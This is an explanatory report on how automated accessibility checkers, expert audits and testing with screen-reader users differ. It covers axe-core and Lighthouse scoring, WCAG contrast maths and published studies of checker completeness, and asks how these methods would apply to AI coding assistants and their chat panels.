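# Automated accessibility checkers and testing with screen-reader users: what each misses, and whether evaluations of AI coding assistants need both

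## What are the ways of finding out whether software works with a screen reader?

Accessibility testing checks whether disabled people can use a website or program. For people who cannot see a screen well enough to read it, this depends largely on how the software works with a screen reader, a program that turns what is on the screen into speech or braille and takes commands from the keyboard. Developers have three main ways of checking this. They can run an automated checker, which compares a page with coded rules; commission an expert audit, in which a specialist inspects the product against published guidelines; or do user testing, which here means watching people who rely on a screen reader attempt real tasks. The three methods can produce different results for the same page, which raises the question of what each would find when applied to AI coding assistants, the language-model tools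 that many programmers now use, and whether anyone is checking.

### What a screen reader does

Sighted people can scan a page for the part they need, but screen-reader users get one item at a time, in order. Hearing a long page from top to bottom is slow, so screen readers offer shortcuts. According to NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide*, the manual of a free screen reader for Windows, pressing H jumps to the next heading, K to the next link, F to the next form field and T to the next table, and adding Shift goes backwards. Another command opens a list of the page's links, headings, form fields or buttons, which the user can filter by typing. These shortcuts depend on the page's code, so H skips a heading that is coded only as large bold text.

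Screen readers use letter keys for both commands and typing, so they have two modes. In browse mode, NVDA presents the page like a flat text document, and the user moves through it with the arrow keys and single letters. In focus mode, nearly every key goes to the control the user is on, so that they can type in a search box, for example. NVDA normally switches modes automatically when the user tabs to a control that needs it. Escape returns to browse mode, and another key lets the user switch manually. If NVDA is still in focus mode in a search box, pressing H to reach the next heading types an "h" instead.

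*Browse and focus modes*, from the Accessibility Developer Guide, explains that the screen reader's cursor is separate from the browser's keyboard focus. Sighted developers tend not to expect this consequence of browse mode. The cursor can rest on any heading or paragraph, even one that cannot take keyboard focus. The cursor and the focus often move together, but a developer who follows only the focus does not know where the user is reading. If a message appears elsewhere on the page, the user may not hear it unless the code makes the screen reader announce it.

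A screen reader works from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that the browser builds from the page's code, and turns it into speech or braille without reading the visual page. *Screen readers*, e-include's guide for people who build websites, says this explains almost every surprise that developers have when they first hear their own site. The information passes through accessibility APIs, which are standard interfaces that let one program find out what another has on its screen. Some screen readers also take information directly from the page's code where the browser permits it, according to the web-design magazine A List Apart. Programs other than browsers have to expose a similar description of themselves. If an editor draws its own text on the screen and exposes nothing, the screen reader has little or nothing to speak.

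Each entry in the tree has a role (the kind of element it is, such as a checkbox) and often a name ("Remember me") and a state (ticked). Ordinary HTML supplies much of this automatically. Cosgrave's *A Brief Intro to the Accessibility Tree* gives the mappings: an `<h2>` becomes a heading of level 2, a `<button>` becomes a button, and a `<div>`, a general-purpose container, becomes "generic", which doesn't help a screen-reader user. Where HTML falls short, developers can add ARIA, a set of attributes that specify an element's name, role and state for assistive technology. One of them, `aria-live`, marks a region whose changes the screen reader should announce.

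If a button's code is `<button>Delete file</button>`, a screen-reader user hears something like "Delete file, button". If a designer replaces the words with a picture of a bin that has no text alternative, sighted users lose very little, but the button loses its name in the accessibility tree and keeps only its role. The user then typically hears only "button", though the exact speech differs between screen readers. On a toolbar of six such icons, the user hears "button" six times. Adding `aria-label="Delete file"` restores the name. The worst version is a `<div>` that only looks like a button and responds to a click. According to e-include, the Tab key skips it and the screen reader does not announce it as a button.

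### The guidelines, and why conformance is the usual target

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are the reference for what a page ought to do. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.2 has 13 guidelines under four principles (content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust). Each guideline has testable requirements called success criteria, at levels A, AA and AAA. Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, sets a minimum contrast between text and background. Criterion 4.1.2, at level A, requires that software can determine the name and role of every control, so the nameless bin icon fails it. New versions add criteria and, with one exception, leave the old ones unchanged, so a page that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1.

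Conformance means meeting every success criterion at a stated level. The Department for Education's *Determine conformance*, which covers that British ministry's own services, requires a service to meet the level in full and applies the claim to whole pages. A criterion with nothing to apply to, such as one on video for a site without video, counts as satisfied. Strictly, then, a service cannot be 71% conformant. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, reports that the French supermarket chain Carrefour defended itself in court with a score of 71% on France's national accessibility standard, roughly double its score of three years before. The court gave it six months to make its website and app conform, with a penalty for each day after that. By Wilson's account, the judges reasoned that the case concerned whether people could use the site, yet they ordered conformance, which is not the same thing.

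Laws still refer to WCAG because regulators need requirements they can write down and check. The European Union uses a technical standard, EN 301 549, whose new version moves from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2. According to the National Disability Authority (2026), an Irish public body, the old version stays in force until the European Commission cites the new one in the Official Journal, which is expected on 16 December 2026. In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) keeps WCAG 2.1 at level AA as the standard for state and local government. It gives these bodies an extra year to comply, until April 2027 for those serving 50,000 people or more and April 2028 for the rest.

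### Three methods and three standards

An automated checker, such as axe-core, WAVE or Lighthouse, loads a page, applies a list of coded rules and reports the elements that break them. It can find the nameless delete button in seconds and the same fault on ten thousand other pages overnight. But if a developer gives the button a meaningless name like "icon-24", a rule that checks only whether a name exists will pass it. The Centre for Excellence in Universal Design's *Always test your site with users who have access needs* lists other questions that require interpretation and that automated software handles badly, such as whether a text alternative suits its image and whether a heading reflects the content under it.

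In an expert audit, a specialist uses judgement to check a site against the accessibility guidelines. W3C's *[Draft] Conformance Evaluation of Web Sites for Accessibility*, an early description of the method, combines automatic, semi-automatic and manual testing. The auditor may well start with a checker, then go through the page by keyboard and usually listen to it with a screen reader. An auditor can recognise, for example, that "icon-24" is a bad name for a button that deletes files. This work takes a specialist's time. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* notes that some criteria need expert human review, while a large site may change hundreds or thousands of times a second. An auditor can't keep up with that, so an audit covers a sample of pages as they were at one time.

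User testing checks whether people can complete a task. For example, a tester asks someone who relies on a screen reader to delete a particular file, then watches. The delete button may be clearly named but come before the list of files in the page's order, so the person reads the whole list looking for it. Or they may press the button, hear nothing, and press it again. An auditor might not foresee either problem. The Scottish Government's *The difference between usability testing and accessibility assessments* describes a data table that is coded correctly but is still too complex to navigate with a screen reader.

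Tests with screen-reader users can be informal or formal. W3C's *Involving Users in Evaluating Web Accessibility* describes a range from asking an acquaintance who uses a screen reader to find some figures in a draft table to running studies with representative users and set tasks. To find barriers, W3C advises having participants think aloud, with the facilitator closely involved, and recording the errors that barriers cause rather than how long each task took. It also lists where a failure may come from: the page's code, the browser, the assistive technology, the person's knowledge of their own tools, or a design that would make anyone fail. A user test involves all of these at once, whereas a checker examines only the page. The test can therefore expose a failure from any of these sources, but someone then has to work out which one caused it.

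Audits and user testing can both involve a screen reader, so they are easy to confuse. It is user testing when a person who depends on the screen reader tries to get something done with it. A sighted person who runs one is doing an audit, or part of one. NVDA has a Speech Viewer, a window that shows everything the program speaks, and Roane State, an American college, recommends it in its *Quick Reference Guide* (2025) to sighted people who are learning NVDA for testing. e-include promises developers a first session in twenty minutes. These are good ways to discover that a button has no name. But a sighted tester can already see the delete button and listens to check that the announcement matches, while a blind user has to find out that the button exists. The tester also lacks the habits of someone who uses a screen reader every day, such as their speech rate, preferred shortcuts and workarounds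 for pages that half function. A blind specialist who goes through a page criterion by criterion is also doing an audit, because they are judging the page against the guidelines.

Another method is to survey users. Era, Zaman and colleagues (2026) ran automated tools on 207 Bangladeshi websites and surveyed 103 young adults about a subset of widely used services. Neither government nor non-government sites did consistently better in the automated tests, but respondents clearly preferred the non-government ones, and complained of unstable systems and interrupted transactions. This fits the idea that checkers detect only part of what matters to users (the researchers ran WAVE, for example, only on home pages). But respondents were recalling their experience, and the researchers did not observe screen-reader users, so the study cannot show which barriers such users would have met.

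W3C advises combining user involvement with conformance evaluation. Watching people use the software uncovers problems that conformance evaluation misses, but a few participants cannot represent everyone with a disability, or even everyone with the same disability.

### Two questions about AI coding assistants

An AI coding assistant is a language model together with the editor, chat panel or terminal program through which a programmer uses it. In its simplest form, it suggests the next few lines of code. In agent mode, it plans a change, edits files and runs commands on its own over many steps, and the programmer reviews the work and accepts or rejects it. Developers and researchers normally score these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as repairing a known bug in an existing project. A program tests the resulting code and reports the share of tasks solved. Usually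 nobody uses the chat panel during a benchmark, so the score doesn't measure what the panel is like to use.

Evaluating an AI coding assistant raises two accessibility questions. One is whether the code it writes is accessible to other people. For example, an assistant asked for a file manager might produce a delete button with a name, or it might put a bin icon on a `<div>`. The output is an ordinary web page, so all three methods apply to it unchanged.

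The other question is whether a blind programmer can use the assistant itself. That person has to notice that a reply has arrived, find the code in it, learn which files have changed and catch mistakes before accepting them, all through speech or braille. W3C states that WCAG applies to AI web interfaces and can also be applied to native software. In a terminal program, a programmer using NVDA may also have to go back through an agent's output line by line with a different set of keys. This is because NVDA has a separate review cursor for reading text where there is no ordinary text cursor, and its manual lists Windows command consoles as an example.

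Whether an assistant writes accessible code and whether its own interface is accessible are separate questions. An assistant could write accessible HTML even if its chat panel doesn't work with the screen reader NVDA, and a blind programmer could work comfortably with an assistant that generates web pages whose buttons lack accessible names.

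## How does an automated checker decide, and what can it not decide?

Axe-core, a free engine from Deque, is a good example of how an automated checker works, because Deque documents each step and because Lighthouse, the tool in Google's Chrome browser, uses axe-core.

### From page to result

The browser first reads the page's HTML, runs its scripts and builds the document tree (the DOM), in which every heading, button and paragraph is a node. It also works out which styles apply to each node. Axe-core is a script that runs inside the finished page. Scripts build much of a modern page, so a tool that reads only the original HTML can test something no visitor sees. Groves makes this complaint in *Automated Web Accessibility Testing Tools Are Not Judges* about a study of American federal websites. All of those sites used JavaScript and styles, but the researchers' tool processed neither.

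The checker then selects elements using rules. According to Deque's *Axe Developer Guide*, each rule has a selector, a pattern that matches elements of a certain type, and sometimes a function that removes exceptions. By default, rules skip hidden elements. Each remaining element goes through one or more checks, which are functions that return true, false or undefined. The rule also specifies whether at least one check, all of them or none must return true.

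Axe-core's rule for button names selects the delete button that has only a picture of a bin on it, then looks for visible text, an `aria-label`, a label elsewhere on the page or a `title`. Any one of these is enough. The button has none, so axe-core records a violation. If the developer adds `aria-label="icon-24"`, the button passes. If the developer uses a clickable `<div>` with the bin as a background picture, the rule never selects it and axe-core reports nothing, though this is the worst version for a screen-reader user. The accessibility consultant Beau Vass describes the same problem with tabs in *A false sense of accessibility*. A checker lists what else a tab needs only after the developer has given the element the role "tab".

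Axe-core sorts its results into passes, violations, inapplicable rules and "incomplete" results, which a person has to review. Deque's *axe-core* documentation promises zero false positives (reported faults that are not real), bugs aside, because developers would soon ignore a tool that kept raising false alarms. To keep that promise, axe-core has to list doubtful cases as incomplete, where they are easy to overlook. Deque's own sample code stops with an error if there are any violations but does nothing about incomplete results.

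### Why a pass proves less than a failure

W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026) sets out a common format for accessibility test rules, so that different tools and testers interpret WCAG in the same way. Each rule states which parts of a page it applies to, what must be true of them, and what information the tester needs, such as the document tree or the styles. It also includes code snippets with the correct result for each, so that toolmakers can test their own programs. The possible outcomes are passed, failed, inapplicable, untested and "cantTell". A checker might report "cantTell" when it can find the elements a rule applies to but a person has to judge them.

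Some ACT rules are for people to apply. A program can exactly test W3C's *Image has non-empty accessible name*, which requires every image to have a name or be marked as decoration. For example, a text alternative that consists of a single space fails. But W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive* needs a person, because it requires the name to serve the same purpose as the image. One of its failing examples is the W3C logo with the text "ERCIM logo". The code has no errors, and it would pass if the image were the ERCIM logo.

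Both rules belong to success criterion 1.1.1, on text alternatives, and W3C interprets their results in the same way. One failure means the page does not satisfy the criterion. If every image passes, the criterion "needs further testing". A checker can therefore prove that a page doesn't conform, but not that it does. Groves founded Tenon, which made a checker with 25 tests for this criterion, and writes that no number of tests would settle whether a page meets it, because that depends on what the author wanted the picture to convey.

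The checker also examines only the code. W3C notes that some combinations of browser and screen reader do not speak the names of SVG graphics, a common format for icons, unless the developer adds an explicit image role. A correctly named graphic without that role can therefore pass the check even though people using those combinations do not hear its name.

### A rule that machines apply well

WCAG criterion 1.4.3 requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between text and background, or 3:1 for large text (at least 18 points, or 14 points in bold). WCAG defines the ratio with a formula, so a program needs no judgement to apply it.

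The formula uses relative luminance, a measure of brightness that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. To find it, the program divides each of the colour's red, green and blue values by 255. It then converts each result *c* to a linear scale, because screen colour codes are not proportional to light. For all but the darkest values, the conversion is ((*c* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. Luminance is a weighted sum of the three converted values:

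*L* = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

The contrast ratio is then (*L* of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (*L* of the darker colour + 0.05).

The grey #767676 has three equal colour values, each 76 in hexadecimal or 118 in decimal. Dividing 118 by 255 gives 0.4627, which converts to 0.1812. Because the values are equal and the weights add up to 1, the luminance is also 0.1812. The contrast ratio against white is 1.05 / 0.2312, or about 4.54, which passes. The next lighter grey, #777777, has the value 119 and a luminance of 0.1845. Its ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48, which fails. Hardly anyone could see the difference between these greys, but every correct program will pass the first and fail the second.

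The calculation becomes less certain when the background isn't one plain colour. W3C's *Text has minimum contrast* compares the pixels of each character with the pixels around it, and fails the character only if no pair has enough contrast. Text that runs across a patchy photograph can therefore pass and still be hard to read, and W3C says there is no clear method for judging legibility in such cases. Rocket Validator's *color contrast*, a guide to axe's test for the stricter AAA level, says that the test does not report text with a background image or text that other elements cover. The W3C rule can also fail text that WCAG allows, because WCAG exempts logos but the rule makes no exception for a logo made of ordinary text.

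### How Lighthouse arrives at a score

Lighthouse runs a selection of axe-core's rules, which it calls audits, and turns the results into a number from 0 to 100. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score* lists a weight of 10, 7 or 3 for each audit, based on Deque's assessment of how badly the fault affects users. Button names and image text alternatives have a weight of 10, contrast and the page title 7, and the order of heading levels 3. Unlighthouse's *Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Guide* gives the formula:

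score = 100 × (weights of the audits passed) / (weights of the audits that apply)

Each audit is pass or fail, with no partial credit. Suppose the audits that apply to a page have weights adding up to 150, and the page passes all of them except the one on button names, which has a weight of 10. Its score is 100 × 140 / 150, or 93. The page gets 93 whether one of its fifty buttons lacks a name or all fifty do, so a developer who fixes 49 of the 50 sees no change. If the developer instead replaces the nameless buttons with clickable `<div>`s that have background pictures, the audit no longer finds a fault. The score rises to 100, but keyboard users can no longer use the buttons.

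### A page that scores 100 and cannot be used

In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to make a page as inaccessible as possible without losing its perfect Lighthouse score. He described the result in *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, on matuzo.at. He began with a simple, accessible page that had a heading, a link, some text and a short form, then shut out one group of users after another:

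- **Screen-reader users:** he put `aria-hidden="true"` on the body of the page, which removes all of its content from the accessibility tree.
- **Keyboard users:** he removed the outline that shows where the focus is, then added a script that cancels every key press.
- **Mouse users:** he made the pointer invisible and turned off clicking.
- **Everyone who can see:** he reduced the page's opacity to 3%, so that the text was almost invisible.

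Lighthouse still gave the page 100. By October 2021, it had begun to catch the hidden body and the faint text, but Matuzović found ways around both checks. He took the links and form controls out of the keyboard order, which satisfied the rule about hidden content, and faded the text with a different style property that the contrast rule didn't check. In a later talk with the same title, available on the conference-video site Conffab, he showed the score falling to 95 and 94 for these two faults and returning to 100 after each workaround. He also ran Axe's browser extension, which found one problem, that users could not skip repeated content, so he added a skip link that led nowhere. WAVE reported the link as broken, so he pointed it at itself, and both tools then reported zero errors.

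Matuzović built this page to fool the tools. It shows that a completely unusable page can get a perfect score, but not how often ordinary pages with a score of 100 are unusable. He says he uses these checkers regularly and is glad to have them. Toolmakers can add a rule for a particular trick once someone has found it, as happened with the hidden body. The cancelled key presses are harder to deal with because code editors and games also intercept keys for good reasons, so a checker would have to work out what each key was supposed to do.

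### What the rules leave undecided

Ordinary pages have unintentional gaps of the same kind, and many involve the meaning of text. Groves gives the example of a picture of a dog with the text alternative "cat", which passes every automated tool. Vass shows a form that visibly asks for the start date of an insurance policy, but the field's hidden label, probably left over from copied code, is "Date of Birth". The field passes because it has a label, but a screen-reader user hears the wrong question.

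A checker's advice can make a fault of this kind worse. In another of Vass's examples, a developer mistakenly gives a paragraph the role of an image. Axe reports that the "image" has no name and suggests adding one. If the developer adds the label "What we do", axe stops reporting the error, but screen-reader users now hear only "graphic, What we do" instead of the paragraph's text. The correct fix is to delete the role.

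Some rules use clues to find doubtful cases. Publishing systems often insert a picture's file name as its text alternative by default. Siteimprove's *Image filename is accessible name for image* looks for text alternatives that match the file name and leaves a person to judge them. Checkers built on language models can try to compare a picture with its description, but their judgements can also be wrong.

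Automated checkers also have trouble with order and relevance. Vass shows three phone plans side by side, with a "Best value" label and a price of $69 above the name of the promotional plan. In the code, the label and price come after the medium plan's heading and before the promotional plan's. Someone listening from top to bottom would reasonably conclude that the medium plan was the best value, and might buy it. The HTML is valid, because a label may come before or after a heading. To catch the problem, a checker would have to determine which plan the label belonged to. Similarly, a description that is useful on one picture is noise on another that is only decorative.

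Other faults appear only after the user interacts with the page. Deque's *Axe Javascript Accessibility API* says axe does not test hidden regions, such as closed menus and dialogs, and tells developers to write tests that open them and run axe again. This works for the states somebody has listed, but a page with ten panels that open and close independently has 1,024 combinations. Even if axe finds no fault in an open dialog, its rules don't check whether keyboard focus moved into the dialog when it opened or returned to the right place when it closed. A developer can write a separate test for that, but must first decide where the focus should go.

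An axe-core run checks the page at one moment, so it can miss problems that depend on how the page changes. A message such as "Saved successfully" may appear, pass the contrast rule and vanish four seconds later. The result doesn't show whether the screen reader announced it or whether the user had time to find it.

Finally, the rules do not test whether anyone can complete a task. Groves has attended usability tests in which every participant failed because of one technical fault that looked minor in its own context. Lighthouse deducts the same number of points for a nameless button in a page's footer as for one at the end of a payment form, where it may prevent the purchase.

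### A chat panel that says nothing

Many of these problems come together in a part of the screen that most AI assistants have. Here is a minimal chat panel, on a page that is otherwise in order:

```html
<div id="reply"></div>
<label for="question">Your question</label>
<input id="question">
<button>Send</button>
```

When the user sends a question, the model's answer arrives in small pieces, and a script adds each one to the container:

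```js
const reply = document.getElementById("reply");
for await (const piece of answer) {
  reply.append(piece);
}
```

A checker would find little wrong here. The input has a label, the button has a name, and the reply text has enough contrast once it has arrived. The `<div>` has no role, so rules about roles do not apply to it. None of the audits in Lighthouse's list tests whether a screen reader announces new text. Axe-core has a check related to announcements, but it applies to form fields that a developer has already linked to an error message.

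A sighted user sees the answer appear, but a screen-reader user who presses Send hears nothing more, because the focus stays on the button while the text changes elsewhere. The reply is in the accessibility tree, so the user can look for it, but they have to guess when, and if they look too early they find an empty space or half a sentence. An auditor could fail the panel under criterion 4.1.3, which requires that assistive software be able to present status messages, including the results of an action, without moving the focus. A program could flag every unannounced change on the page, but it would also flag clocks, advertisements and character counters unless it could work out which changes the user was waiting for.

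The usual fix is to make the container a live region with `aria-live`, so that the screen reader speaks its changes wherever the user is on the page. With the value `polite`, the screen reader waits for a pause before it speaks. With `assertive`, it interrupts whatever it is saying, which suits urgent warnings. Adding `aria-atomic="true"` makes it read the whole region after each change instead of only the new part. This helps with a score such as "3–1", where hearing only the new digit would be confusing.

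On a streaming reply, the same settings can cause the opposite fault, too much speech. Suppose a 200-word answer arrives one word at a time in an atomic region, which the screen reader rereads in full after each update. It would read one word, then two, then three, and so on up to 200, for a total of 20,100 words. At 300 words a minute, that would take 67 minutes, while reading the answer once takes 40 seconds. If the region is also assertive, each update interrupts the one before, and the user may hear the opening words repeatedly while trying to do something else. Browsers and screen readers combine or drop some updates, so the exact effect varies, but a panel like this can be harder to use than a silent one.

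| How the developer sets up the panel | What the user is likely to hear | Rule-based result |
|---|---|---|
| No live region | Nothing | No violation |
| `aria-live="asertive"` (misspelt) | Nothing | Violation: invalid value |
| `aria-live="assertive"` with `aria-atomic="true"` | The start of the reply, repeatedly | No violation |
| `aria-live="polite"` | The reply in fragments, perhaps with delays | No violation |
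| A silent reply, with a separate polite region that announces "Reply ready" | One short message | No violation |

Only the version with the spelling mistake breaks a rule, although it sounds identical to the version with no live region. Correcting the spelling but leaving the region atomic would remove the violation but start the interruptions. The last two versions are both defensible. Some people may want to hear an answer as it arrives, and others may prefer a short notice so they can read the answer at their own speed, especially if it contains code.

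## What share of accessibility problems do automated checkers find?

Published estimates range from under 4% to 57%, partly because the tools differ and partly because testers divide what a checker finds by different totals. Some count the success criteria it can test, some count every faulty element on real pages, and others plant faults on their own test page and count how many the checker catches. In OpenAccess' *Automated accessibility testing*, an accessibility practitioner considers such percentages meaningless without that context and suspects that some bloggers choose sample pages that make the tools look bad.

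### Coverage, completeness and correctness

Coverage is the share of success criteria for which a checker has at least one test. Completeness is the share of real violations that the checker finds. Correctness is the share of its reported violations that are real.

High coverage doesn't guarantee high completeness. A checker that tests only whether each image has a text alternative covers criterion 1.1.1, but it misses inaccurate alternatives, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. A checker can also be complete without being correct. If it reported every image on the page, it would find all the bad text alternatives, but most of its reports might be false.

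Suppose a page violates 10 criteria in 100 places, and a checker has tests for four of those criteria. Those four account for 60 of the places, because one of them is contrast and the designer used the same pale grey throughout. The checker covers 40% of the page's problems if we count criteria and 60% if we count places. Neither figure is its completeness, because a test for a criterion won't necessarily catch every violation of it. If the checker finds 45 of the 60 places and also reports five false positives, its completeness is 45% (45 of 100) and its correctness is 90% (45 of 50).

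These totals include only violations of the guidelines, so a problem that no guideline covers doesn't count as a miss.

### Counting every faulty element

Deque has published both kinds of count for its own customers, based on more than 2,000 first-time audits in which its staff tested over 13,000 pages or page states with axe-core and by hand. Axe-core found problems under 16 of the 50 criteria in WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA, or 32%, but it found 169,242 of the 294,958 individual problems, or 57%. Deque sells testing tools, and says it published the analysis to disprove the common belief that automated testing covers only 20 to 30% of accessibility.

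The gap between 32% and 57% exists because a few criteria produce most of the problems, and axe-core handles several of those well. Deque's figures for some of the criteria show how uneven the results are:

| Criterion | Problems in the audits | Share that axe-core found |
|---|---|---|
| Text contrast (1.4.3) | 88,714 | 83% |
| Structure and relationships in the code (1.3.1) | 36,382 | 45% |
| Parsing, or well-formed code (4.1.1) | 34,488 | 90% |
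| Text alternatives (1.1.1) | 23,701 | 68% |
| Focus order (2.4.3) | 9,553 | 0% |
| Keyboard operation (2.1.1) | 9,412 | 2% |
| Meaningful reading order (1.3.2) | 3,313 | 0% |

Contrast accounts for 30% of the problems, though it makes no difference to someone who listens to the page. If contrast problems are excluded, the share that axe-core found falls from 57% to 46%. It falls to 37% if parsing problems are also excluded, since WCAG 2.2 dropped the parsing criterion. Axe-core found almost none of the problems with keyboard operation or focus order, which can stop a screen-reader user completely.

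Deque prefers to count individual problems because a developer usually has to fix them one at a time, so ten unlabelled form fields take more work than one. The 57% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the share of repairs a checker can identify, but a poorer guide to the share of users' difficulties it would find, because minor and serious faults count the same. Deque counted a fault in a shared header or footer only once, however many pages repeated it, and says that counting every repeat would have raised the automated share.

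### Pages with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults a real page has, so testers can instead build a page and put a known number of faults into it.

The best-known example, now old, is *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (Duran, 2017). Duran and colleagues at the British Government Digital Service (GDS) filled a page with 143 faults in 19 categories and ran ten tools on it, all free or free to try. Tenon reported the most faults as errors or warnings (37%), while Google's developer tools reported 17%. If prompts for a person to check something are also counted, Asqatasun found the most, with 41%. All ten tools missed 42 of the faults (29%), including long passages in italics and links distinguished from other text only by colour.

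GDS later added tools and revised the results. Its April 2018 results table, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, covers 13 tools and 142 faults. The tools definitely identified between 13% (Nu Html Checker) and 40% (SortSite) of the faults, with axe at 29%. Counting prompts for human checking raises the Functional Accessibility Evaluator from 28% to 50% but axe only from 29% to 30%, so the ranking depends on whether a prompt counts as finding a fault. HTTP Archive, which scans 17 million sites a month with Lighthouse and other tools, still cites the GDS comparison in its 2025 analysis as evidence that popular tools all detect less than half of accessibility errors.

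Specialists who criticised the page disagreed about whether the tools' scores were too low or too high. Moore (2017), in *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage*, a mailing-list discussion of the article, doubted that some of the planted faults, such as empty table cells, were errors. If they weren't, the tools were right to ignore them and should have scored higher. Steve Green, commenting under Duran's article, thought the scores were too high because the page had no date pickers, carousels or scripted replacements for ordinary form controls, which cause many of the serious failures he sees and which tools handle badly. Wilco Fiers, who helped to run W3C's work on standard test rules, added that nobody designs a checker for such an unrealistic page. Anika Henke, who answered comments about the GDS results, accepted that the examples lacked context and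 suggested that an ideal test page would be fully accessible except for the fault under test.

Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* describes a test closer to that ideal. In autumn 2023 the company took a standard theme for online shops, removed its accessibility faults, and then planted 104 new ones across 31 pages. There was at least one for each of the 47 WCAG 2.1 criteria that could apply to a shop, and each fault occurred only once on the whole site. Equal Entry then ran six scanners: axe, Siteimprove, AudioEye, Stark, Level Access and TPGi. It published the results without names because many of the tools' terms of use forbid benchmarking. The last column here is a calculation from its figures:

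| Scanner | Faults found, of 104 | Completeness | False positives | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.8% | 63 | 7% |
| B | 9 | 8.7% | 12 | 43% |
| C | 7 | 6.7% | 46 | 13% |
| D | 11 | 10.6% | 2 | 85% |
| E | 9 | 8.7% | 3 | 75% |
| F | 4 | 3.8% | 474 | under 1% |

Scanner F reported the most problems but found the fewest real faults, with about 119 false reports for each true one. A buyer who chose a scanner by its number of reports would get the worst of the six. Someone has to investigate each false report, and real faults are easy to miss among them. The Department for Education's *Accessibility tools and testing*, reviewed in August 2026, tells teams to check results by hand to remove false positives and to avoid assuming that anything the tool didn't report is fine.

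These completeness figures are much lower than Deque's mainly because of how Equal Entry built the site. It chose faults that its staff commonly find by hand and spread them over nearly all the criteria. No fault occurred twice, so no scanner could score well by finding the same pale text on every page. Equal Entry also ignored anything a scanner labelled an alert rather than a violation. Even so, 11 of 104 is low. Deque's count suggests that a good checker can find at least some faults under about a third of the criteria, so one might expect it to score about a third on a site with roughly equal numbers of faults per criterion. Evidently the scanners missed many faults even under criteria that they test.

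The sponsors' interests differ too. Evinced, which makes a competing tool, paid for Equal Entry's study, and the two companies agreed to leave that tool out. Equal Entry sells manual testing. Low scores suit both companies, and a high score suits Deque. These interests could affect the results without anyone cheating, because the choice of which faults to count can change a score substantially.

### Comparing checkers with experts

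Academic researchers have usually taken a third approach, comparing each tool's reports with the problems experts find by inspecting real pages. Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013), in *Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools*, did this with six tools and WCAG 2.0. The results are out of date because the tools are more than ten years old, but the study set out the three measures clearly. Coverage was at most 50% of the success criteria, and completeness ranged from 14% to 38%. Some of the more complete tools had a correctness of only 66 to 71%, which Vigo and colleagues attributed to a trade-off in which a tool designed to catch as many violations as possible also raises more false alarms. Equal Entry's scanner D suggests that the trade-off isn't universal, since it found the most faults and had the fewest false positives.

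Groves, Tenon's founder, objected to the study's subtitle, "Measuring the harm of sole reliance on automated tests". In *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, he wrote that the study contains no evidence that anyone relied on automated tests alone, or that this had harmed anybody. He had worked for several toolmakers and could not recall one that claimed complete coverage. In his experience, organisations often did no accessibility testing at all.

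Groves also criticised the method. He said three of the six tools (TAW, Total Validator and AChecker) were a poor choice because they didn't read the finished page. The three expert judges each used their own mix of tools, including the automated checker WAVE, without a set procedure. If they couldn't agree, they consulted a legally blind specialist, whom Groves did not accept as a stand-in for disabled users in general. The researchers published raw counts of problems but didn't describe each problem or give the tools' versions or settings.

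According to Groves, Vigo replied that the team had shared its data so that others could try to replicate the results. In Bugs Become Features' *Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools Only Produce a 60-70% Correctness*, a colleague from Vigo's laboratory similarly argued that anyone who disliked the choice of pages, experts or tools could choose others and rerun the experiment. This is a fair point, but it doesn't answer Groves's complaint that nobody could reproduce the original study from raw counts. The colleague also treats 60 to 70% correctness as the paper's main result for tools in general, but Vigo and colleagues report 66 to 71% for only some of the tools. Their paper was mainly about what tools miss, which correctness doesn't measure.

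Groves is right about the title, because the paper measures what tools miss, not what happens to organisations that depend on them. His point about weak tools matters less than it seems. Tools that can't read the finished page may explain the low end of the range, but the highest completeness among the six tools was only 38%. The six included SortSite and Worldspace, which Groves says do read the finished page, so the better tools also missed most of what the experts found.

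Vigo and colleagues acknowledged that experts make mistakes and that their count of violations was an estimate. Groves argued that a benchmark can't be based on an inaccurate measure. In a 2010 study by Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false.

Errors of that size can distort a tool's score. Suppose a page has 100 real problems. Experts with those error rates list 85 problems, of which 68 are real and 17 are not. A checker finds 40 real problems, including 12 that the experts missed, and reports no false ones. Measured against the experts' list, it has found 28 of 85 problems, so its completeness appears to be 33% when it is really 40%. The other 12 problems it found count as false positives, so its correctness appears to be 70% when it is really 100%.

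Vigo's judges discussed their findings with one another, which should have removed some mistakes. Commercial audits don't always have that safeguard, and OpenAccess's guide describes audit reports in which most of the "issues" were false positives. Deque's figure also depends on its auditors, though less heavily. If they made errors at the rates in the 2010 study, there would be about 148,000 real problems for people to find rather than 126,000, and axe-core's share would fall from 57% to 53%.

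### What a second checker adds

The GDS results suggest that running several checkers catches more problems than running one. The best single tool found about 40% of the planted faults, while the ten tools together flagged 71%, although that total includes warnings and prompts as well as definite errors.

In *Accessibility Metatesting*, Pool (2023) looked for a small set of tools that would make the rest unnecessary. He used nine tools, including axe-core, WAVE and IBM's Equal Access, to test 121 web pages important to his employer, the American health company CVS Health. Because different tools have different names for the same fault, he first sorted their 1,327 tests into 245 kinds of issue.

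He found no such set. QualWeb reported the most instances (23,715) and Continuum the fewest (3,089), but adding Continuum to QualWeb still increased the total by 13%. Every tool reported at least seven kinds of issue that no other tool did, and there were 112 such kinds in all. Eight tools found links with no accessible name, an apparently simple fault, but WAVE found 240 of them and the Nu Html Checker found two. Some of the gaps arose because 49 of the 1,089 attempts to run a tool on a page failed.

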